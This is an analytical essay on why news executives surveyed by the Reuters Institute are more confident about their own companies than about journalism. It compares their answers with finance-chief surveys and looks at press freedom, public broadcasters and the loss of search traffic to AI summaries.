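The Irish Times gave two reasons why executives might be more hopeful about their own companies than about the industry. One was that a leader who expects to fail won't stay in the job for long, and the other was that optimism, "like charity, begins at home".

The remark about leaders who last describes survivor selection among leaders. If pessimists leave their posts, most of those left to survey are optimists. The remark about charity describes comparative optimism, the tendency to rate one's own prospects above those of similar people or firms, which could affect leaders from their first day in the job. Executives may also say they are confident because staff, lenders and owners expect it, whatever they privately think. Any of these could produce a confidence gap even if the companies surveyed were no stronger than the rest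 of the industry.

### Leaders who last

An editor who expects the paper to close has good reason to look for another job, and an owner may replace a chief executive who keeps predicting failure. The people who remain will be more confident than those who left, but they aren't necessarily wrong. If the paper does close, its editor was right to be pessimistic, and editors elsewhere may be right to be confident. This selection produces misplaced confidence only when leaders stay because they are hopeful by temperament rather than because they have read the accounts correctly.

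If news companies keep optimistic people and lose pessimistic ones, though, the leaders who remain should be more confident about both journalism and their own companies. Selection can explain the gap only if it depends on what leaders think of their own company in particular. It probably does to some extent, because executives who have given up on their own newspaper will struggle to ask its owner for next year's budget, while giving up on journalism wouldn't stop them from running a profitable paper.

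Hiring could have a similar effect. Suppose five equally able candidates for chief executive each make an honest estimate of how far they could raise profits, and the board picks the one with the highest estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the highest estimate will on average be 1.16 standard deviations too high. The board therefore tends to hire someone who overestimates the company's prospects, even though the candidates' estimates are right on average.

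Suppose 38% of new appointees are confident about their company, the same share as were confident about journalism in 2026, and nobody changes their mind afterwards. For the share to settle at 53% through selection alone, leaders who lack confidence would have to leave about 1.8 times as often as the others. That would raise the odds of being confident from 38:62 to 53:47.

That difference in departure rates is possible, but it would change overall confidence slowly. If 10% of the confident leaders and 18% of the others left each year, the share of confident leaders would take about five years to get halfway from 38% to 53%. Company confidence fell by 31 points between the surveys for 2022 and 2023, and the gap grew from one point to 15 between 2024 and 2025. Departures can't explain such fast changes, so unless the Institute reached very different people, many executives must have changed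 their minds.

The argument also applies to only some of the respondents. Of the 280, 64 were chief executives or managing directors, the people most likely to lose their jobs for expecting failure. A head of digital can warn that the company is in trouble and keep the job, and the warnings may even help. If selection mattered much, chief executives should be more confident about their companies than heads of digital are, which the Institute could check because it recorded job titles.

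### Comparative optimism and neglected competitors

Comparative optimism, the tendency to rate one's own chances above those of similar people or firms, doesn't depend on who leaves the industry. Weinstein wrote about unrealistic optimism in 1980, and in 1988 Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg found that entrepreneurs rated their own business as far more likely to succeed than similar businesses.

Any one of those entrepreneurs could have been right, but they could not all have been right if the "similar businesses" were one another's. If every owner in a group estimates their own chance of success accurately, the average estimate equals the group's success rate. So if owners on average rate their own chances well above the group's, they are either too optimistic about themselves or too pessimistic about everyone else.

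The same reasoning doesn't apply directly to the Reuters Institute's survey, which asked about journalism rather than similar companies. An executive can rate their own company above journalism without rating it above any competitor.

In 1999, Camerer and Lovallo described how people who enter a market tend to neglect their competitors, which could also affect news companies. Suppose a country's readers will take out 400,000 new digital subscriptions next year, and 100 publishers each plan to sell 10,000. Each plan may look sensible to the people who wrote it, who know their own product, prices and marketing budget. But the plans add up to a million subscriptions, and the average publisher will sell only 4,000.

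An executive who thinks mainly about the company's own plan will feel confident about the company. The same person, asked about journalism, may think about the whole market and feel less sure. Executives know more about their own plans than about anyone else's, so this can happen without vanity. News companies also have similar plans, which an executive thinking mainly about one company could overlook. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, original investigations and on-the-ground reporting had a net score of +91, which means that at least 91% of those who answered wanted to focus on them more.

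A fixed tendency to favour one's own firm should produce a fairly steady gap, but the gap almost vanished in 2024. Comparative optimism may be weaker when the main threat leaves little room for interpretation. An executive can hope that readers tired of AI-generated material will return to trusted brands, but it is harder to be hopeful about an energy bill. This explanation would fit the shift from financial worries in the survey for 2024 to political ones a year later, although no survey question could test it.

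### The need to sound confident

A chief executive who tells investors that the company will have a bad year can make the year worse. The risk is smaller in the Institute's survey because the Institute publishes answers only as totals. It quotes written comments with permission and leaves out names and organisations on request. In the 2026 report, the president of a leading South American media company complained anonymously that populist politicians were putting pressure on news organisations and their business model. Justin Stevens, director of news at Australia's ABC, put his name to a much more cheerful comment about working in news.

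Executives sometimes go unnamed even when they aren't sharing bad news. The Reuters Institute's 2022 report, for example, doesn't name a chief technology officer at "a successful subscription publisher" who described how innovation was becoming more important to the company's growth.

Respondents may not have felt completely anonymous, though. Only invited people could take part, so the Institute may know who answered, and Newman consults for news companies. Some executives may also have repeated their optimistic message so often that they answered out of habit or had come to believe it.

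Other answers suggest that many respondents were willing to say unflattering things about their employers. Around a fifth expected their company to lose more than 75% of its search traffic within three years. Asked about their newsrooms' AI projects, 42% called the results "limited" and 44% called them "promising". About half complained of competition between internal groups. And 47% did not say they were confident about their company's prospects. If leaders felt a strong need to sound confident, it would also be hard to explain why only 44% said they were in 2023.

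Executives could also have a reason to sound gloomy about journalism. The Reuters Institute's 2022 report named many traditional media companies among the lobbyists behind the debate on regulating technology platforms, and described publishers' efforts to get platforms to pay for news. An industry that wants help from governments has an interest in describing journalism as endangered, and executives who are used to making that case might make it again in a survey. Exaggerated gloom would widen the gap without making anyone more confident about their own company. There is no evidence that executives did exaggerate, though, and it would be hard to tell exaggeration apart from real worry.

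### Finance chiefs in other industries

If leaders generally favour their own firms, executives outside news should show a similar gap. The CFO Survey, run by Duke University and the Federal Reserve Banks of Richmond and Atlanta, asks chief financial officers of US firms to rate their optimism about their own company and the US economy from 0 to 100. In the third quarter of 2026 the averages were 69.7 and 60.3, a gap of 9.4 points, according to the Richmond Fed's *Data & Results* (2026). Just over 500 firms answered, between 17 August and 4 September. A quarter earlier the averages were 70.7 and 60.6.

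A difference in average ratings can't be read directly as a difference in the share of people who are confident. To see how the two might relate, we can suppose that the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 and that everyone above some cut-off is confident.

| Cut-off for "confident" | Confident about own company | Confident about the economy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
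| 50 | 84% | 70% | 14 |
| 70 | 49% | 31% | 18 |
| 90 | 16% | 7% | 9 |

The standard deviation is invented, but with it the 9.4-point difference in ratings could easily correspond to a 15-point gap in shares.

A quarterly survey by two accountancy bodies, the AICPA and CIMA, allows a more direct comparison because it reports percentages. It asks chief executives, finance chiefs and controllers (who run a company's accounting) about the next 12 months. In May 2026, 49% of 212 respondents were optimistic about their own organisation and almost a third about the US economy, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Optimism mixed among US finance leaders*. AICPA and CIMA's *Economic Optimism Slips While Company Confidence Holds Firm Amid Ongoing Uncertainty* (2026) called this a growing divide.

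The table shows that result alongside earlier ones. The 2024 figures come from the Journal of Accountancy's *Finance execs waver on economy, remain neutral on their own businesses*, and those for the first half of 2025 come from its *Economic optimism slides again amid tariff uncertainty* (2025). Its *Optimism, while tempered, is up among finance leaders* provides the figures for the end of 2025 and the own-organisation figure for early 2026.

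| Quarter | Optimistic about own organisation | Optimistic about the US economy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2024 | 49% | 43% | 6 |
| Q2 2024 | 48% | 35% | 13 |
| Q1 2025 | 50% | 47% | 3 |
| Q2 2025 | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Q4 2025 | 41% | 28% | 13 |
| Q1 2026 | 47% | 39% | 8 |
| Q2 2026 | 49% | almost a third | about 16 |

O'Bannon (2026) reported in *Business Confidence Holds Steady Amid Inflation, Energy Costs and Global Uncertainty* that business confidence then held steady in the round published on 3 December 2026.

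The news executives' 15-point gap is therefore ordinary, though towards the upper end. The seven gaps in the table average about 10 points, and the latest is as large as the news executives'. Samples of 212 and 280 are also too small to measure small differences between gaps reliably. Even if both samples were random, two gaps might have to differ by as much as 13 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

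The comparison is inexact in other ways. All the respondents in these two surveys work in the US, and most work more closely with company finances than an editor-in-chief does. They also compare their company with a whole economy, which includes industries doing much better or worse than their own. A news company has more in common with journalism than an average firm has with the US economy, so one might expect a smaller gap among news executives.

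A question about the respondent's own industry would be closer to the Institute's question about journalism. The Conference Board, a business research group, asks chief executives about their industry and the economy. Leaders of large firms became less hopeful about both in the second quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Richmond Fed Finds CFOs Trust Own Firm's Prospects Over US Economy* (2026). In the same quarter, finance chiefs in the CFO Survey became slightly more optimistic about their own firms. The two surveys asked different people different questions, but the results suggest that executives may see their industry as part of the outside world, separate from their own firm.

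### What moves when the gap changes

Finance chiefs' views of their own firms hardly changed as they became gloomier about the economy. PYMNTS reported that the average own-company rating in the CFO Survey was 71.3 in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 70.7 in the second quarter of 2026. Over the same period, the average rating for the economy fell from 66 to 60.6, which widened the gap between the two ratings from about five points to ten.

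The accountancy bodies' survey shows a similar pattern. The share of respondents who were optimistic about the US economy rose from 14% in the second quarter of 2023 to 67% at the end of 2024. The shares in the table who were optimistic about their own organisation all lie between 37% and 50%. At the end of 2024, more respondents must have been optimistic about the economy than about their own organisation, unless the share for their own organisation had reached at least 67%, far above any figure in the table.

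News executives' confidence in their own companies has varied more than their confidence in journalism. Company confidence has ranged from 44% to 75% since 2020, while the known figures for confidence in journalism range from 38% to 60%. A lasting tendency to think well of one's own firm fits the finance chiefs much better than the news executives, many of whom lost confidence in their companies within a year.

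The CFO Survey also gives some reason to doubt that the gap arises because the publishers surveyed are stronger than the industry. In the second quarter of 2026, firms with at least 500 employees gave average ratings of 73.2 for themselves and 63 for the economy. Both were more than two points above the averages for all firms, but the gap between them was 10.2 points, compared with 10.1 for all firms. If news executives answer in the same way, those at unusually strong publishers would be more confident about both their companies and journalism, and the gap would be about the same. However, size is only a rough guide to strength, and executives at a large publisher know more about smaller rivals' troubles than executives at a large manufacturer know about the whole economy.

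Finance chiefs' ratings of their own firms vary with the firms' circumstances. In the third quarter of 2026, the Richmond Fed found that optimism rose at large companies and fell at small firms and those short of finance. We would expect this pattern if respondents knew something about their prospects, but they could all still have rated those prospects too highly.

### Optimistic ratings and realistic forecasts

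The CFO Survey also asks for growth forecasts, so it can be used to check whether higher optimism about one's own firm goes with much higher forecasts. In the third quarter of 2026, respondents expected their firms' revenue to grow by an average of 7.7% in 2026 and their prices by 5.3%, which implies revenue growth of about 2.3% after price rises (1.077 / 1.053). Their forecasts for 2027, 7.2% and 4.5%, imply about 2.6%. They expected the US economy to grow by 1.9% in real terms over the next four quarters.

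By this measure, the finance chiefs expected their own firms to outgrow the economy by less than one percentage point. The medians, which a few very hopeful firms can't pull up, show no advantage. The median forecasts were for revenue to grow 5% in both years and for prices to rise 4% in 2026 and 3% in 2027, which gives real growth of roughly 1% and 1.9%. The median forecast for the economy was 2%.

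This calculation is rough because a firm's revenue includes what it pays suppliers, which gross domestic product avoids counting twice. The forecast periods also only partly overlap, and the surveyed firms are not the whole economy. Still, people who rated their own company nine points above the economy gave growth forecasts for the two that nearly matched. Their optimism may partly reflect how they feel about a business they know and can influence, rather than an inflated revenue forecast. The same could be true of the 53% of news executives who said they were confident about their own companies.

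### Climate coverage and the news people choose

The Institute's survey for 2022 shows a much larger difference of this kind in ratings of climate change coverage. Only 34% of respondents rated the news media's coverage as good and 29% called it poor, but 65% rated their own organisation's coverage as good. This 31-point difference was about twice the confidence gap in the same survey. If the same people answered both questions, at least 31% of them must have rated their own organisation's coverage as good but not the news media's.

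Both climate questions were about the quality of work on the same subject, and neither required a prediction. The confidence questions were about the futures of journalism and of a company's business, which can differ. The climate result therefore looks more like plain favouritism than the confidence gap does.

Executives' higher rating of their own climate coverage could still be partly accurate. Respondents said that newsrooms lacked money for specialist journalists and that original climate coverage often involved expensive travel. Large, well-funded newsrooms can afford both more easily, and the survey probably reached many of them. Executives also read their own coverage closely and may know other outlets' work mainly from headlines. To settle the matter, independent assessors would have to rate climate stories from respondents' newsrooms and from others without knowing who had published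 them.

Audiences similarly trust the news they use more than news in general. This difference can arise without bias because people choose their news, and someone who distrusts most newspapers may read the one they trust. Executives also choose where they work, though less freely. An editor with several offers will tend to avoid a company that is about to run out of money, and can then be right to feel more confident about the new employer than about the industry.

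### How accurate judgments can look like optimism

In 2011, Harris and Hahn, and separately Benoît and Dubra, showed that patterns like these can arise without bias. More than half of a group can be better off than average when the average is the mean rather than the median. Suppose 10 of 100 publishers will close next year and every publisher already knows its fate. The average risk of closing is 10%, but the 90 survivors face no risk, so 90% of publishers can correctly say that they are safer than average.

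Rating scales can make the same honest answers look biased. Suppose the publishers rate their risk from −3 (far below average) to +3 (far above), and the 90 survivors answer −1 because their risk is only ten percentage points below average. The ten that will close have a risk 90 points above average, but the highest answer they can give is +3. The average answer is then (90 × −1 + 10 × 3) / 100 = −0.6, which makes the group look too optimistic even though each publisher gave a reasonable answer.

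Publishers don't know what will happen to them, but learning from experience can have a similar effect. Suppose 100 publishers are robust and 100 are fragile, and none knows which it is. The next year, 5 robust publishers and 60 fragile ones lose money.

| | Robust | Fragile | Chance of being robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not lose money | 95 | 40 | 70% |
| Lost money | 5 | 60 | 8% |
| All | 100 | 100 | 50% |

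The 135 publishers that did not lose money, 68% of the total, can each conclude that they are probably robust, although only half of all publishers are. If executives tick "confident" when they put the chance above 60%, 68% would be confident about their own company. None would be confident about the industry, because they would all put the chance that a typical publisher is robust at 50%. The gap would be 68 points even though no executive was biased.

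The chances in the right-hand column are correct on average, because 135 publishers with a 70% chance and 65 with an 8% chance make about 100 robust publishers, which is the true number. The apparent overconfidence comes from converting each chance into a yes-or-no answer and counting the yeses. The Institute's published shares have the same weakness, so even a very large gap could not show by itself that executives overrate their companies.

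However, executives' better knowledge of their own companies does not fully explain the results. Greater knowledge should reduce neutral answers, but it should increase both "confident" and "not confident" answers. In the survey for 2025, 12% were not confident about their company, while in the survey for 2026, 18% were not confident about journalism. The comparison is imperfect because the years differ, but it suggests that executives viewed their companies more favourably overall, not just more definitely. Good company results, a sample of strong companies or optimism could each explain that.

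### Data that could separate bias from self-knowledge

The best test would follow the same companies for a year after the survey. Each executive would give the percentage chance that the company's revenue will grow, and the Institute would later compare the answers with the accounts. Suppose the results looked like this, with two groups of equal size:

| | Average chance given | Companies that grew |
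|---|---|---|
| More confident half | 80% | 65% |
| Less confident half | 50% | 35% |
| All | 65% | 50% |

The more confident executives did run better companies, so their answers reflected real knowledge. But they and the less confident executives were both 15 points too hopeful. A debate over whether self-knowledge or bias explains the gap may miss that both can be present.

This test would work even with a sample of unusually strong publishers, because it compares each forecast with that company's actual result. It would need to run for several years, though, because one bad year for the whole industry, such as 2022, would make sensible forecasts look too hopeful. Forecasts that were too hopeful in both good and bad years would be much stronger evidence of bias.

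The Institute could also ask executives about "publishers similar to yours". This would separate how they rate their company against similar publishers from how they rate those publishers against journalism as a whole. Executives who rated their company level with similar publishers and both above journalism would be making a judgment about journalism rather than favouring their own firm. To measure the pressure to sound confident, the Institute could ask a randomly chosen half of respondents to answer under their own names and promise the other half anonymity, even from its own staff.

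Another check would be to have each executive also rate the prospects of two or three named rivals, so that every company had one rating from inside and several from outside. If the inside ratings were consistently higher, either the executives were too hopeful about their own companies or they knew of strengths that their rivals did not. Comparing the ratings with the next year's accounts would show which had been closer.

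## The explanation that journalism and a news business have different prospects

Executives may have been more confident about their own companies than about journalism because the two questions cover different things. The company question is mainly about money, while the journalism question also covers press freedom and public trust. A newspaper can do well financially in a year when press freedom or public trust declines.

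News executives could be right to feel confident about their own companies and worried about journalism, even if those companies are not unusually strong, because a publisher can sometimes increase its profit by cutting reporting. Suppose ten regional newspapers each pay €50,000 a year for a court reporter whose stories bring in only €20,000 from subscriptions and advertising. A newspaper that drops the post is €30,000 a year better off. If all ten drop it, their combined annual profit rises by €300,000, but nobody covers the courts.

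The example works because court reporting benefits people who never pay for it, such as a defendant who gets a fairer hearing because a reporter is present. The same explanation fits the 2026 survey only if executives' doubts about journalism concern things that do their own companies little harm in the coming year.

### AI and lost audiences

The Reuters Institute's 2026 report lists three main worries from the executives' written comments: AI and the loss of visibility in search and on social media, weakening contact with younger and less interested people, and politicians who ignore, denigrate or undermine the press. The report's summary gives a slightly different list of political attacks, the loss of US aid and falling traffic. Newman's abstract adds low trust and the declining influence of established media. Political attacks are on all three lists, but none gives the number of executives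 who raised each worry, so readers can't rank the worries.

AI is the factor that least separates journalism's prospects from a company's. Jan Willem Sanders, managing director of the Dutch investigative site Follow the Money, wrote that the pace of AI-driven change was hard to predict but that its impact "will be undeniable". When people read a chatbot's summary instead of visiting the publisher's site, journalism loses influence because they may never notice who did the reporting, and the company loses the income from their visit.

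Losing touch with young people may hurt journalism well before it hurts a news company. The Reuters Institute cites a US poll in which most teenagers had negative views of journalists, and many believed journalists make up quotes. A publisher with mostly middle-aged subscribers may lose little money from this in 2026 and a great deal by 2040. Both survey questions covered only the next year, so such a slow change should have had little effect on either answer. But executives may think further ahead when asked about journalism than when asked about a company that has just set its annual budget.

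The Digital News Report, published six months after the executives' survey, supports this worry. Its press release, the Reuters Institute's *Platforms overtake publishers to become the leading sources of news globally* (2026), reports that interest in news had fallen in many countries, as had trust. The Institute described news as "less trusted, less central to daily life, and harder to monetise". The difficulty of making money from news is a problem for companies as much as for journalism.

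Irish results from the same study show how publishers can keep the public's trust while trust in news declines. *Digital News Report Ireland*, published by the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán and based on a survey of 2,053 people in early 2026, found that trust in established Irish news organisations remained strong. But overall trust in news had fallen, and more people were avoiding the news. Rónán Ó Domhnaill, the regulator's media development commissioner, attributed the fall to unease about the social media, search engines and AI tools through which people come across news, and saw no collapse of confidence in professional journalism.

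If Ó Domhnaill is right, an Irish editor could truthfully say that the public trusts their paper but not "the news". News avoidance would still hurt the paper, because people who avoid the news will also read less of the titles they trust.

### Political and legal attacks

Political pressure is a clearer example of something that can hurt journalism without hurting a news business. Politicians can bypass reporters by talking to sympathetic podcasters or by starting their own shows, as California's governor, Gavin Newsom, did in February 2025. A newspaper that misses an interview this way loses hardly any revenue, but the public misses the questions its reporter would have asked. A politician who bypasses reporters can even be good for business, as many publishers expected Donald Trump to be in his second term.

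Lawsuits can set a company's interests against those of journalism. When the Reuters Institute published its 2026 report, Trump was suing The Wall Street Journal and The New York Times, and had settled with ABC and CBS. Settling ends an expensive and uncertain case, which a broadcaster's shareholders may welcome, but it may encourage politicians to sue other newsrooms. Newman suggested that restoring some confidence might take "brave owners" willing to stand up to legal threats.

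Press freedom has since deteriorated further. Reporters Without Borders' *2026 RSF Index* (2026), an annual assessment of 180 countries and territories, recorded the lowest average score in its 25-year history. It placed 52.2% of countries and territories in its two worst categories, up from 13.7% in 2002, though the comparison is rough because the method changed in 2022. The legal score fell in 110 of the 180, which Reporters Without Borders blamed on the misuse of national security laws and the growing use of SLAPPs, abusive lawsuits intended to silence critics. The United States dropped seven places to 64th.

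Much of this decline happened far from the surveyed executives, most of whom worked in Europe or the US. Norway, for instance, came first in the index for the tenth year running. The survey question about journalism doesn't specify a country, so a Norwegian executive could be confident about their company in Oslo and worried about reporters in Russia, which was holding 48 journalists in prison in April 2026. The published results don't show how many executives were thinking of their own country.

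Where repression is severe, however, a company's prospects depend on press freedom. In Hong Kong, the newspaper Apple Daily closed in 2021 after the authorities froze its assets, and a court recently sentenced its publisher, Jimmy Lai, to 20 years in prison.

The state of the news business also affects journalism. According to the Reuters Institute, Reporters Without Borders in its 2025 index named the media's worsening finances as a key driver of the decline in press freedom, because poorer news organisations depend more on governments and their supporters. Financial trouble can therefore weaken journalism even where no politician attacks it.

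### Aid cuts and public broadcasters

The loss of American aid damaged journalism but probably had little direct effect on most of the companies surveyed. The US government froze more than $250 million in aid to independent media around the world. Only 18% of publishers in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey named philanthropists and foundations as an important source of revenue, which suggests that few relied on grants of this kind. That share had fallen from the year before, after the cuts, so some respondents may well have lost money.

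The US also drastically cut staff at the agency that oversees its international broadcasters. Voice of America, Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty and Radio Free Asia closed, suspended or reduced services in countries where, according to Reporters Without Borders, they had been among the last reliable sources of information. These cuts did not prevent a newspaper group in London or Stockholm from selling as many subscriptions as before.

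Public broadcasters are in a different position because politicians can cut their income. In 2020, when these broadcasters' confidence was low, the Reuters Institute noted that many faced falling audiences for scheduled programmes, competition from Netflix and Spotify, and attacks from populist politicians and commercial media owners.

By 2026, Reform UK, Germany's AfD and the Sweden Democrats all wanted to reduce the scope and funding of public service media. The BBC's director general and its head of news had resigned after a row with Trump over the editing of a speech, and Trump was claiming $10 billion in damages. Political attacks are therefore also a business risk for public broadcasters. If politics explains much of the confidence gap, the gap should be smaller at public broadcasters than at commercial publishers, because the same threat would lower executives' confidence in both journalism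 and their own organisations.

Since the survey, Swiss voters have rejected a proposal to cut the household broadcasting fee from 335 to 200 francs a year and exempt all businesses, which would have roughly halved the fee income of the national public broadcaster, SRG. Zeller (2026) reports in *Popular initiative to halve SRG funding clearly rejected* that 61.95% voted against the proposal on 8 March 2026, although early polls had suggested it would narrowly pass. Voters aged 18 to 34 rejected it by almost the same margin, even though young people have been moving away from traditional media.

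In a statement issued the same day, *The rejection of the initiative ‘200 francs is enough!’ marks the will* (2026), SRG SSR welcomed the vote as a commitment to a diverse public service with roots in the regions. It still faces a smaller cut, because the government will lower the household fee to 312 francs in 2027 and 300 in 2029, a reduction of about 10%, and exempt many more businesses from 2027.

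Zeller also notes that the initiative aimed to give private media companies more freedom by shrinking SRG. If that had worked, Switzerland would have had less public service journalism and its commercial publishers would have had better prospects. An executive at one of those publishers could have welcomed the result for the company's sake but regretted it for journalism's.

### Growing companies in a smaller industry

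Newman concluded that the news industry may shrink while some businesses thrive. Suppose a city has two newspapers, each with 40 journalists and 30,000 subscribers. One closes, and the other gains 10,000 of its subscribers and hires 10 of its journalists. The surviving paper now has a third more subscribers and a quarter more journalists, but the city has 50 newspaper journalists instead of 80 and 40,000 newspaper subscribers instead of 60,000.

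Those who stop paying may also be poorer than those who stay. In the Reuters Institute's survey for 2022, 47% of respondents worried that subscriptions might be pushing journalism towards richer and more educated audiences and leaving others behind. Many leaders of public broadcasters disagreed, although the Institute's research found that their organisations, too, were struggling to reach younger and less educated people online.

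Yet subscriptions were also a major reason for publishers' confidence that year. Styli Charalambous, chief executive of South Africa's Daily Maverick, wrote that the opportunity for growth "at the company level is there for us". The Daily Maverick let members pay what they could afford, which shows that a company can reduce the conflict between reader revenue and wide access. Other attempts to reduce it were small. In Portugal, for example, lottery money paid for 20,000 free digital subscriptions, about one for every 500 people in the country.

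In local news, too, a few companies can succeed while the sector as a whole declines. In the Reuters Institute's 2020 survey, executives had particularly low confidence in public interest journalism, and there was widespread concern about the decline of local news. Two years later, executives were again concerned about the finances of local publications.

New local companies can grow quickly without replacing much of the reporting a city has lost. The Manchester Mill, a newsletter launched during the pandemic, had almost 1,000 subscribers paying £7 a month when the Reuters Institute's 2022 report described it. That comes to about £84,000 a year, enough to pay perhaps two or three journalists. Its owners had good reason to feel confident, but a newsroom of that size can cover only a fraction of what happens in Manchester.

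A company can also do worse while journalism as a whole changes little. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, 39% of respondents worried about losing their best editorial staff to the creator economy, in which journalists build their own audiences through newsletters or video channels. The Wire, an Indian news site, gives the example of Dave Jorgenson, who presented videos for The Washington Post until July 2025. Many viewers followed him when he left, and the Post's YouTube channel lost much of its audience. Departures like this should make executives less confident about their companies than about journalism, but the survey found the opposite.

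### The hope that trusted news will gain value

Many executives think the spread of unreliable AI-made material will make accurate reporting more valuable. Justin Stevens, director of news at Australia's ABC, called this "an incredible time to be in News and journalism" and said the public was looking for trustworthy information. Le Quoc Minh, editor-in-chief of the Vietnamese newspaper Nhan Dan, wrote that with social media full of fake news, "it's the right time for journalism to prove its value". The Wire similarly suggested that verification, accountability and human input might set journalism apart from AI slop.

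Neither Stevens nor Le Quoc Minh runs a newsroom that depends on selling trustworthy news. The Australian government funds the ABC, and Nhan Dan is the newspaper of Vietnam's ruling Communist Party. A commercial publisher benefits only if readers can tell reliable reporting from the rest, and if enough of them pay for it or visit the site often enough to attract advertisers. The Irish results are some evidence that readers can tell the difference, since established outlets kept the public's trust while overall trust fell that year. The US teenagers' opinion of journalists is a bad sign for both conditions.

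Publishers also have more reason to defend their own reputation than journalism's. The Reuters Institute observed that publishers had so far run marketing campaigns for individual brands, and suggested a more coordinated effort might be necessary. A newspaper that advertises its own accuracy gets most of the benefit. If it pays for a campaign about the value of journalism, its competitors benefit too, so each publisher has an incentive to let the others pay. The reputations of individual titles could then improve while journalism's stayed poor.

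### How far the two sets of prospects overlap

Journalism and news companies share many of the same problems, which limits how much of the gap this explanation can account for. We can write a company's prospects as *C* = *s* + *f* and journalism's as *J* = *s* + *p*. Here *s* stands for conditions that affect both, such as search traffic, *f* for the company's own circumstances, and *p* for conditions that affect journalism as a public institution, such as press freedom. Then:

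*C* − *J* = (*s* + *f*) − (*s* + *p*) = *f* − *p*

Conditions that affect journalism and an executive's own company equally don't explain the gap in confidence between them. AI, for example, could make executives much less confident about both without widening the gap. It helps to explain the gap only if executives expect it to harm journalism more than their own company. Shared conditions would, however, help to explain why confidence in both has fallen since 2022.

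A shared problem can affect one answer more than the other. Between the surveys for 2022 and 2024, when costs were rising and advertising was weak, executives' confidence in their own companies fell about twice as far as their confidence in journalism. We would expect this if executives see journalism as partly, but not only, a business.

The shift from financial to political worries when the gap reopened in 2025 also fits this explanation. So does the 2020 survey, in which the gap was widest and executives were concerned about local news and pressure on reporters. But three surveys are little evidence, and the Institute may have chosen which worries to report after seeing the percentages.

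A problem with this explanation is that finance chiefs in other industries are also more optimistic about their own firms than about the US economy, by a margin that may be similar. Both of those questions are about business, so a 15-point gap could arise even if news executives gave no thought to press freedom or the public's access to news.

The Institute could test this explanation by asking a randomly chosen half of its respondents about "the news industry's business prospects" instead of "journalism's prospects". If about 53% of that half were confident about the industry's business while the other half remained at 38% for journalism, the gap between executives' confidence in their own companies and in journalism would mostly reflect doubts about journalism's public role. If both halves were near 38%, executives would be as doubtful about other publishers' finances as about journalism,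 and the difference between journalism and the news business would explain little of the gap.

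## Whether publishers' plans justify their confidence

Executives have more reason to be confident if their companies have plans that could work. The Irish Times doubted that publishers have such plans. In a column, it described an industry "caught between contradictory imperatives": to invest in distinctive human journalism while automating everything else, to promote personalities while protecting the institution's credibility, and to optimise for AI platforms that may never send many readers. It concluded that perhaps nobody really knows what will work.

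Part of the contradiction comes from combining different companies' answers. If 60 of 100 publishers automate and the other 40 hire reporters, the industry is doing both, but no single company has conflicting plans. Newman predicted a similar split in the Reuters Institute's 2026 report. He called it a "barbell effect", with distinctive human journalism at one end, heavily automated publishing at the other, and a squeeze on publishers in between.

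Other tensions exist within a single company, and how much they matter depends on how much income the plans have to replace. The best-measured threat to that income is the loss of search traffic.

### The search forecast and the traffic since

The forecast that search traffic would fall by 43% in three years is presumably an average, since respondents answered with a slider that ran from +100% to −100%. A few expected their company to lose less than 20% of its search traffic, while about a fifth expected a loss of more than 75%.

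The executives forecast a 43% fall in search referrals over three years, or about 17% a year. The Reuters Institute compared this with data from Chartbeat, a company that measures traffic on news sites. In the year to November 2025, Google search referrals to 2,576 sites fell by 33% worldwide, 38% in the US and 17% in Europe. Three more years at the European rate would produce the 43% fall that the executives expected, while three at the worldwide rate would produce a fall of 70% (1 − 0.67³). So the forecast was in line with the trend for a European publisher and optimistic for an American one. The fifth who expected to lose more than 75% were close to the American trend, which implies a fall of 76%.

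Later measurements have been worse. Chartbeat's *Navigating the New Traffic Landscape* (2026) reported that page views from Google Search fell by 34% between December 2024 and December 2025. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that Google referrals to hundreds of publishers fell by 40% from July 2025 to July 2026, twice as steeply as in the previous year. If that fall was steady, publishers lost about 27% of their Google traffic in the seven months after the survey. The decline would then have to slow to about 10% a year for the three-year forecast to hold.

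The whole forecast may already have come true in North America. Rijo (2026), in *Search drops to 12% of North American publisher pageviews, Chartbeat finds*, reported that search supplied 12% of publishers' page views there in the third quarter of 2026, down from 21% a year earlier. Southern (2026), in *Search Share Fell To 12% For North American Publishers*, cautioned that the same data doesn't by itself mean fewer visits from search. Other traffic might have grown. But Rijo also reported that overall traffic held steady. If that was true in North America, page views from search fell by about 43% (1 − 12/21) in a year.

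The losses vary widely by region. In Chartbeat's data for the second quarter of 2026, search's share of page views in Africa had risen from 41% to 48%, PPC Land reported. The share had not fallen in Central Asia that quarter either, but a quarter later it was down 20 points, so a single regional figure may be misleading.

The loss of search traffic also varies with a publisher's size. Over two years, search referrals fell 60% at sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day, 47% at medium-sized sites and 22% at large ones, according to Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Medium-sized sites have at most 100,000 page views a day, so most of the surveyed executives probably work for publishers in the large group. A 22% loss over two years is unpleasant, but these executives could still be confident about their own companies.

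Large publishers have lost Google traffic too, though. Ziff Davis, a big American digital publisher, said its unpaid Google referrals fell by about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). At eight major UK publishing groups, Google referrals fell by 7.1% between the first and second quarters of 2025. Reeves (2026), in *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*, projected from this that Google would send them half as many page views by the third quarter of 2027. That projection is the weakest of these figures because it extends one quarter's change over more than two years, and people may read less news in spring than in winter.

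### How much of the fall AI Overviews caused

Newman wrote in January that it was "not clear" how much of the decline AI Overviews had caused. The overviews appeared on about 10% of US search results at the time, and Google largely kept them off searches about hard news. Publishers of lifestyle material, weather forecasts, TV guides and horoscopes were more exposed.

Two studies have since produced very different estimates. Saharsh Agarwal and Ananya Sen found that AI Overviews cut clicks to publishers by 40% without making users more satisfied with their search results, according to Radsch (2026) in *No Cure Without Evidence?*. A University of Washington paper found that AI Overviews cut search referrals to Wikipedia by only about 5%, according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. Google disputes the measure used in the Wikipedia paper.

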